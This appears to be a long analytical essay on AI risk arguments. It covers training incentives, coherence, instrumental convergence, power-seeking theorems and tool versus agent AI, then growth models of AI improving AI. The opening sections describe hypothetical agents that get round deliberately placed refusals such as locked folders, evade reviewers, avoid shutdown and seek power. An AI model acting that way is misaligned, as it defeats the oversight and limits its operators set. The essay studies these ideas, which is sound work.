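The same habit makes little difference on a 10-step task, where it raises success from 90% to 95%, but on a 500-step task it raises success about twelvefold, from 0.7% to 8%.

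Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. Suppose a model recovers from errors in half of its attempts at 100-step tasks and gives up at the first error in the other half. If each round of training reproduces the two patterns in proportion to their success, recovery accounts for 62% of attempts after one round and 93% after five. Real training is less regular, but it also favours recovery, even though the engineers asked only for finished tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the general claim that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. The calculation supports that claim for long tasks with many obstacles, but gives it little support for short ones.

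Customers pay for this kind of persistence, but it becomes harmful when people have put the obstacle there on purpose. Suppose one obstacle in ten is a refusal, such as a locked folder, and the rest are ordinary faults. An agent that recovers from half the faults but stops at every refusal completes the 100-step task 58% of the time. One that also gets round half the refusals completes it 61% of the time. Now suppose that reviewers catch half of these evasions and mark the task as failed. Stopping at a refusal also counts as failure, so an agent that is caught scores no worse than if it had stopped. The evasive agent therefore still scores 59%, and training still favours it.

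Developers can remove this incentive by giving credit for stopping or by penalising evasion more heavily than failure. To do this, they need to know which obstacles matter and detect enough evasions. The advantage in the example is also small, so other parts of training could outweigh it.

Even the evasive agent is only weakly goal-directed, since it breaks a rule to finish its task and then stops. A stable aim must carry over from one task to the next. Training could produce such an aim if it helps with many tasks, and it need not be the one the developers intended. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers moved it to an environment full of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

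Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as training covers more situations. He notes that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a bad strategy. He asked the model GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours to find a cancer cure faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a model would do after long training to maximise a score, because a system can understand people's wishes without acting on them. But Thorstad is right that a key-collecting program is very different from an AI that would sacrifice humanity to its goal.

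### Pressure towards coherence

The third route applies to systems that already have preferences. Coherence arguments hold that a system whose preferences conflict can lose things it values, which gives it a reason to make them consistent. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of an AI assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. The assistant upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant prefers its owner to have more money, it has reason to weigh money the same way in every choice. It would then waste less and pursue its preferences more effectively.

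Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that twitches on the ground is a perfect maximiser if its utility function assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Coherence therefore rules out no behaviour, so it does not show that a system will be goal-directed in any worrying sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* judges this argument technically sound but incomplete.

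Grace replied that the question is which behaviour becomes more likely, and that this depends on what is going on inside the system. She compared two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other are arguing over whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably move once the argument is over. Similarly, an assistant with conflicting preferences about gyms and money will probably become a shrewder buyer of gym memberships. It is much less likely to resolve the conflict by coming to want that exact series of purchases.

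The pressure on AI systems to become coherent is real but not necessarily strong. Grace notes that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Attempts to repair inconsistent preferences can also fail. In her example, a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences still run in a circle. A system without anything like preferences has nothing to repair. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that there will be "non-zero pressure" towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directedness, in systems that already have some of it.

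The best reply is that the system doesn't have to repair itself, because its makers also lose money when it buys useless gym classes, and they can retrain it or switch to a competitor's product. But this makes the third route depend on the first two, and it produces only as much consistency as customers will pay for. Experiments are needed to find out how coherent current models are.

### Instrumental convergence

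The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that a strongly goal-directed system would be unsafe even if its goal were harmless. He warned that even a chess-playing robot, unless its makers designed it very carefully, would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In a talk on the same subject, Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Much of his conclusion follows from that definition. A program that ranks the legal moves on a board may play chess very well without being intelligent in his sense, because it doesn't evaluate any other way to win.

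Bostrom (2012) developed the idea into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue similar means to them, a point MIRI later made in reply to Pinker.

Thorstad argues that people use "instrumental convergence" for three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An argument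 for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, but evidence that power is useful supports only the weakest.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea its best-known mathematical form. They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the highest possible total reward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. They define the power of a state s as

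POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the highest total reward that an agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent can no longer influence it. The average is over many possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

For example, let every state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1. If an agent can never leave its shutdown state, that state has power 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two states and stay in either for ever has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With nine such states to choose from, the power is 9/10.

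An optimal agent tends to avoid shutdown because shutdown is only one of many states it could end up in. Suppose an agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, and can either shut down or carry on and settle in any of 99 other states. Across all the ways of assigning 100 different reward values to these 100 states, shutdown gets the highest value in 1%. In the other 99%, the optimal policy is to keep running. Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind for environments in which one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's normal score.

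The proofs assume an optimal policy and a finite world whose current state the agent can see. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and later work loosened the optimality assumption. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to a broad class of decision-makers that people can redirect from one goal to another. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the theory to learned policies. But *The Veto Variable* also notes Turner's argument that trained policies do not optimise reward, so a finished network need not aim at the reward used to train it.

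A bigger problem is that "most" refers to a count of possible reward functions, and developers don't choose among these at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that good reward functions may still be hard to specify. Thorstad shows how much the result depends on the way one counts. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 900 states and the rest of the world still has 99, the highest-reward state is in Dreamland in about 90% of the possible orderings of states by reward. By the same reasoning used to predict resistance to shutdown, most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland. If that seems absurd, because a sensible agent would treat all 900 states as much the same, then we can learn little about real agents from the original count either.

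*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more limited version. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, though he doubts that training has to produce one, and treats it as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position, but also that some positions cannot be ranked by power. Predicting a choice between two such positions requires some knowledge of the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position the agent can rule out any single outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In another it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. If nine outcomes are worth 1 to the agent and one is worth 0, the first position is better, with an expected value of 1 against 11/12. If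 only one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the second is better, at 1/4 against 1/9.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting an agent's behaviour when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal. He thinks it may predict little when there are many rivals and seeking power is risky and takes a lot of resources. The argument about an AI's motives therefore depends partly on the speed of takeoff. A fast takeoff could put one system so far ahead that seizing control seemed to involve little risk or effort, while in a gradual takeoff it would more probably face competitors of similar strength.

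Seeking power does not always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds that even randomly chosen desires would bias a rational agent towards leaving less to chance and keeping its present desires. Thorstad cites Gallow's further point that disempowering people might reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

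### Limited services instead of agents

These incentives weaken when an agent gives less weight to later rewards. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. Turner and colleagues observe that if the rewards for two rooms come from the same distribution, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either room, even if one offers more options later.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed keeping tasks limited in this way by building general AI from many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents and another design chips, and together they could offer everything people want from a superintelligent agent. A translation service has little use for more resources once it finishes the document. Drexler still took concerns about agents seriously, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes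 his remark that the importance of those concerns is "assumed, not debated".

Holden Karnofsky had made a related proposal for "tool AI", using Google Maps as his example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents in competition, partly because agents are faster. If a person's approval takes up half the time of every decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall rate, so a trading firm that removes the person gains a large advantage. Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so with enough training it should match any tool, and it can do better wherever actions help, for example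 by choosing which data to learn from. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the AI is itself one of its owner's resources, so when a planning tool looks for the best use of those resources, its best plan may be to put the AI to work.

The argument from speed is convincing where delay is a serious disadvantage. The argument from intelligence uses "action" very broadly. Many of Branwen's examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine closely, and a network can make these without pursuing any goal in the outside world. Drexler's limits on time and resources can also still apply without a person in the loop, since a service can act without approval and still end after an hour. People are most likely to relax those limits when they want longer tasks done. A service that runs a factory for a year has a use for money, information and its own continued operation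 throughout that year.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, agrees with Pinker that intelligence implies no drive to dominate. Turner and colleagues cite his 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador as an example of the view that people fear power-seeking AI because they attribute human traits to machines. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports the claim that intelligence alone implies no such drive. But the agents in Turner and colleagues' theorems have no human instincts, and most of them avoid shutdown because it leaves them fewer options. The disagreement is therefore about whether trained systems will resemble those agents closely enough to behave the same way, which the theorems do not establish.

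Theory gives good reason to expect some pressure towards goal-directedness wherever developers train systems on long tasks and customers pay for finished work. The strength of that pressure cannot be predicted from theory alone, because it depends on how often systems are rewarded for evading restrictions and how far habits carry over from one task to another. Nor does theory settle whether the resulting behaviour would be harmful or useful. The persistence that gets an agent past a locked folder could equally keep it working on a safety test that a less determined system would have abandoned.

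## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute now called MIRI, debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI that rewrites its own code improves the thing doing the rewriting, whereas people invented farming and science without redesigning their brains. He thought one system might go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours, too quickly for anyone else to catch up. Hanson expected the gains to spread. He thought most progress comes from many small innovations, which firms sell to one another or copy, so a project that relied on its own discoveries would struggle to stay ahead.

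Yudkowsky argued largely by analogy with the evolution of the human brain, and Hanson by analogy with past accelerations in economic growth. Economists have since modeled the question with equations in which better AI does more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find.

### The basic model

Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate the two effects in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with AI researchers that share a fixed stock of chips. At first the chips can run one researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough improvements to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18, so progress slows even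 though the workforce keeps growing. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, later ones are faster still, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

The general version has two equations. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed set of chips, and let R be all the research done so far. Then

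S = R^r and dR/dt = kS,

where k sets the initial speed. The parameter r, the returns to software research, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The improved software does that research twice as fast, and each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

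times as long as the last. Tripling the papers for each doubling corresponds to r ≈ 0.63, and raising them by half corresponds to r ≈ 1.7.

If r is below 1, every doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, doublings take equal time and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, doublings get shorter so quickly that their total length is finite. With a first doubling of six months and r = 1.2, the total is

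6 + 6(0.891) + 6(0.891)² + … = 6/(1 − 0.891) ≈ 55 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) | Time at which S becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | 148 months | never |
| 1 | 100% | 60 months | never |
| 1.2 | 89% | 38 months | 55 months |
| 2 | 71% | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |

The equations stop describing reality at some point before the date when S becomes infinite. The table shows that r above 1 doesn't by itself produce a fast takeoff. At r = 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes more than three years if the first doubling takes six months. All the times scale with the first doubling, so if that took one month, the same improvement would take a little over six months.

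The initial speed of progress can matter more than r. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling takes one month and r = 0.7, which makes each doubling take 35% longer than the last. Software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year before progress slows further. They compare this, very roughly, with the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware together. In their scenario, though, AI systems could already do all of AI research at the start of the year.

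The value of r also matters to the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Suppose two companies follow the r = 2 path in the table, one three months behind the other. When the follower starts, the leader's software is 1.4 times as good. Fifteen months later it is 4.9 times as good. At r = 1 the ratio stays at 1.4, and at r = 0.8 it shrinks to 1.3. Yudkowsky's scenario of a runaway leader therefore requires r to be above 1. It also requires secrecy, because the calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, which Hanson doubted.

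### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, with both rates measured in logarithms. This works because, if research effort grows by a steady percentage each year, cumulative research R eventually grows at the same rate, and software efficiency S = R^r grows r times as fast.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use estimates that efficiency triples each year, meaning that developers need a third as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. They assume that research inputs, chiefly staff and chips, also triple. This gives

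r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1,

exactly on the threshold between slowing down and speeding up. Other estimates that they list would move it far to either side. One puts efficiency gains at only 1.5-fold a year for small models, counting pretraining alone, and another puts them at tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If inputs triple in both cases, r is about 0.4 with the low figure and 2.1 with the high one.

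The estimate of r also depends on which inputs are counted. A researcher who counted only staff would get r ≈ 1.6 if staff numbers doubled each year while efficiency tripled. This calculation would omit the extra chips those staff used, so some of the progress the chips made possible would look like a high return to labour.

Eth and Davidson, who measured effort by the number of human researchers, conclude that r is probably above 1. Their evidence on efficiency includes image recognition, where the computing power needed to run an algorithm of constant accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), gives estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the range extends below it. Ho and Whitfill want experiments because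 the existing data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

More elaborate simulations have the same uncertainty, because they show what follows from a range of guesses without making the guesses more accurate. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden ran thousands of possible values through a growth model, and one reader objected that they had understated how crude their inputs were.

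### Computing power as a bottleneck

In the basic model, a thousand times as many AI researchers do a thousand times as much research. But researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips stays the same, the extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting to use them.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, written σ. Suppose salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. If a cost-minimising company responds by using 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a shortage of one by using more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input increasingly limits what the lab can do.

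A standard formula with equal weight on each input shows the difference. Let K be computing power, L research labour and F the resulting research effort:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose computing power (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, and labour then increases a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed. If σ = 2, research effort rises 266-fold. If σ = 1, the formula becomes √(KL) and research effort rises 32-fold. If σ = ½, research effort nearly doubles, and more labour cannot raise it above 2.

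Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this implies for recursive self-improvement with fixed hardware. By an explosion they mean growth that becomes infinite in finite time. They write the rate of improvement in algorithms as

dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ.

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the ease of further progress, and λ, which is at most 1, reflects the waste when many researchers work in parallel. With σ above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, which is the same as r > 1 if r = λ/(1 − φ). With σ below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so an explosion requires φ > 1. If φ were above 1, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, and it is hard to reconcile with the history of industries such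 as agriculture and semiconductors, which have needed ever more research effort to improve at a steady rate.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from the business database PitchBook, salaries from company accounts and job advertisements, and the price of computing power from chip rental rates. They tested how the amount of computing power per employee changed with its price relative to salaries.

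During that decade computing power became far cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If total computing power is what researchers need, the companies seem to have switched to the cheaper input, and the estimate is σ = 2.58, well above 1.

Whitfill and Wu's alternative assumption is that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, because an idea that works on a small model may fail on a big one. They count these experiments by dividing a company's research computing power by the amount it uses to train its leading models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even relative to salaries, yet the share of spending that went to staff fell. This suggests that companies probably could not easily replace experiments with staff. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't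 allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, additional researchers would be useless without additional experiments.

The same records therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are enough. The data cannot show which is right because Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of how much computing power went to research. They assumed it was a third of the amount used for training, in every company and every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Getting the ratio wrong would matter little if the true ratio were constant. But a constant ratio also implies that the number of large experiments never changed, which is a strong assumption about the input they were studying. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could badly distort their estimate for large experiments.

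Their estimate of 2.58, based on total computing power, is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, although too close to distinguish from it.

Eth and Davidson are more optimistic that AI researchers could get round the shortage, since better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need in the past. Whitfill and Wu in effect reply that better algorithms also improve the leading models, so an experiment that has to match those models still takes the same share of a company's chips. Researchers could get round this by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, the same chips can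 run a thousand tests. A fixed advantage from smaller tests doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating from them would steadily ease the shortage.

### The time each generation takes

Even a lab with plenty of chips has to wait for a training run to finish, which may take months, before the new model can work on its successor. The basic equations leave out this delay, so in them every improvement contributes to research immediately.

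Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. He shows that if it is fixed, ability can never become infinite at a finite date, however large the improvements are. Let A_n be the ability of the nth generation, and let each generation improve on the last by an amount f(A_n):

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n).

If each generation takes three months, a year allows four finite improvements to a finite starting level, and the result is still finite. A graph of ability against time can therefore become extremely steep, but it has no vertical asymptote, meaning there is no date at which ability would become infinite.

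For example, let f(A) = A² and let ability start at 1. In a continuous equation with the same f, ability becomes infinite after the time of a single generation. With separate generations, it has only reached 2 by then, but it goes on to reach 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth generation, more than three million. If each generation takes three months, this takes fifteen months, so a takeoff can be fast even without an asymptote.

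An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Ord uses an example that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. Suppose AI systems do all the work needed to double computing speeds, and they run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. If the nth generation instead took 1/n years, the total would be 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit, so there would be no asymptote. When the generations fit into a finite period, the improvements need not be large and can even get smaller, as long as their sum is unbounded.

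Ord doubts that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The software around a model can change in seconds, but he expects such changes to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Training a better model currently takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

His result also corrects a shortcut in many economic models. They use equations of the form dA/dt = kA^p, in which any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. (Ord calls the exponent r, but it is not the r of the basic model. The two are related by p = 2 − 1/r, so both have their threshold at 1.) Other equations behave differently. If

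dA/dt = A log A,

then log A grows exponentially and A grows as the exponential of an exponential. The growth rate rises for ever, yet A is finite at every date. Ord thinks such an equation could arise if A counted AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues sharing ideas increased. Among continuous equations this behaviour is a rarity. When the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, it becomes the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth.

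This makes an explosion hard to recognise from early measurements. If an ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the next, many economic models would imply an asymptote, but the pattern could continue indefinitely without one. We cannot tell from growth over a short period how the relationship between ability and progress will later change. Ord therefore suggests that AI companies also report their generation times.

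He thinks an explosion could plausibly pass through several phases. AI would first shorten the generation time, so growth would accelerate. Once generations could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much faster rate than before, and then slow near some ceiling. Even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would fit a decade of progress into each year.

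### Cunningham and colleagues' feedback loops

Eth and Davidson, like Whitfill and Wu, model what happens once AI can do all of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the partial help AI already gives is enough to start a self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as growth in AI capabilities that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time.

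AI progress can be drawn as quantities joined by arrows. One arrow runs from algorithmic efficiency to AI capabilities, because better algorithms produce better models from the same chips. Another runs from capabilities to new algorithmic improvements, because better models help with research. These improvements raise efficiency, which closes the loop. A separate, shorter loop represents the effect of existing algorithms on the ease of finding new ones.

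Each arrow has a strength, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the quantity behind the arrow rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the strengths along it, and the total is the sum over all loops. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates on its own. With some rearrangement, the condition becomes

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to efficiency) > 1.

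They estimate the return to research, which is the ratio of growth rates, at about 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI computes by combining many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Judging by past models, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which is a response of 6.5 in their units. With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research as the last. For efficiency to keep doubling at the same pace, the extra 4.5 points therefore have to double research effort, which is about 15% more research per point.

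No one has measured this response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

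Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI abilities, found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Research output also rises by less than a person's productivity does, because labour is only one of the inputs.

However, their conclusion depends heavily on a return to research of 1. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, the highest estimate on their list, instead of threefold, the return would be about 2.1. The product would then be about 1.2 with a fourfold productivity gain, which is enough for acceleration, and about 0.6 with a twofold gain. The answer is therefore "probably not yet" rather than a clear no. It is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research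 computing power that staff used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

An acceleration could start and then stall. Suppose a training method has two steps that each take half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing power, the whole process would only be twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result cheaply, such as making a program run faster on a given chip, and less where researchers need expensive trials to learn whether a new design works. They call an acceleration that stalls in this way a growth spurt.

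The models also allow for a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at the skills that improve algorithms but not at most other work. Such a system might solve old problems in mathematics while remaining mediocre at running a hospital. This matters for accidental harm because a narrow acceleration might include finding software flaws, which is also easy to check.

AI can also improve AI through revenue. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. This loop is slower than one that runs through software alone, because it requires building factories and power stations. But it eases the shortage of computing power, and the combined strength of the two loops can exceed 1 even when neither does alone.

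Which loop dominates also affects whether Yudkowsky's picture or Hanson's is closer to the truth. According to Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, an explosion in software alone would probably begin in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. If an explosion required better chip technology, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. If it required far more factories, power would spread further, perhaps to China and the Gulf states. The bottlenecks that slow an explosion are therefore also reasons to doubt that one company could carry it out alone.

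### How far software could improve

A return above 1 would not matter for long if algorithms were already close to the best possible. They seem to have had a great deal of room to improve in recent years. Cunningham and colleagues report that training a model to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text took about 700 times less computing time in 2026 than in 2019.

Eth and Davidson point out that software can't improve without limit, because a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs and signals take time to cross a chip. As software approaches its limits, r has to fall. They do not know how much progress would happen before then, and r could fall much earlier for other reasons.

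Ord describes several lower ceilings. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program, and the best silicon chip far worse than the best computer that physics allows. Training data may lack information about some subjects, especially knowledge that people never write down. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn certain facts and could lose an unbalanced game. An explosion might stop at any of these points, which writers overlook when they assume it would end in near-omniscience.

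Progress that stops far below the physical limits could still bring great change. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that GPT-4's training used 100,000 to a million times as much effective computing power as GPT-2's, counting both the extra chips and the better algorithms. GPT-2 was barely coherent, while GPT-4 could answer questions on most subjects fluently. If the thousandfold software improvement in the table applied fully to training, it would provide at least half as many doublings of effective computing power as separated the two models.

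The main reason to doubt that it would apply fully is that many algorithmic improvements seem to work best with very large amounts of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developers get more chips. If real algorithms behave like this, AI researchers with fixed hardware would soon run out of useful discoveries. But the pattern may also have arisen because developers expected to have more chips each year and looked for algorithms that would use them. Researchers whose supply of chips had stopped growing would have reason to look for different ones.

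MacAskill and Moorhouse base their own argument on growth in computing power as well as better software. They note that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. Each year, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold, algorithms have become about three times as efficient, and improvements made after pretraining have added roughly another factor of three. They estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. If AI did 1% as much research as people and its contribution grew 25-fold each year, it would do about six times as much as people after two years. They conclude from such reasoning that AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

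Chan and colleagues consider an explosion in AI research possible, but it would require that the returns to research stay high enough and that either experiments need little compute or the supply of chips grows. They call the evidence for such an explosion preliminary.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not need returns above 1, because they assume that hardware growth will continue. That growth depends on developers getting money, electricity and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that AI labour is a good replacement for human researchers in fields far from computing, though they accept that this will be truer in some fields than in others. They expect the greatest acceleration in mathematics, computer science and computational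 biology, and much less in particle physics or drug development, where researchers have to wait for an accelerator or a clinical trial.

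## Sudden jumps in past technologies and in AI benchmarks

Growth models allow either a smooth or an abrupt acceleration, depending on quantities that nobody has measured well. The history of technology is another source of evidence. Predicting a sudden leap in AI requires a special explanation if inventions have almost never arrived a century ahead of trend, but not if they often have. History may also include cases in which a complex system gained dangerous power that nobody had planned, which should be very rare if the engineering-difficulty argument is right.

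### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now raises it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly fell outside it. If a century without progress ends with a century's worth of progress at once, the jump is zero, because the record has only caught up with the earlier trend.

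*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps of ten years or more across 38 trends, 39 of them large. Many of these came from patchy data, and only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that superconducts at unusually high temperatures. The most dramatic jump came from nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as effective as the same weight of TNT to twice as effective. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT.

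Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large robust jump, but the chance that an arbitrary technology will have one is probably lower, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions through Facebook, Quora and a cash bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They describe their cases as probably heavily skewed towards large jumps (AI Impacts, 2019). Even in this sample, large robust jumps accounted for only about 14% of total progress.

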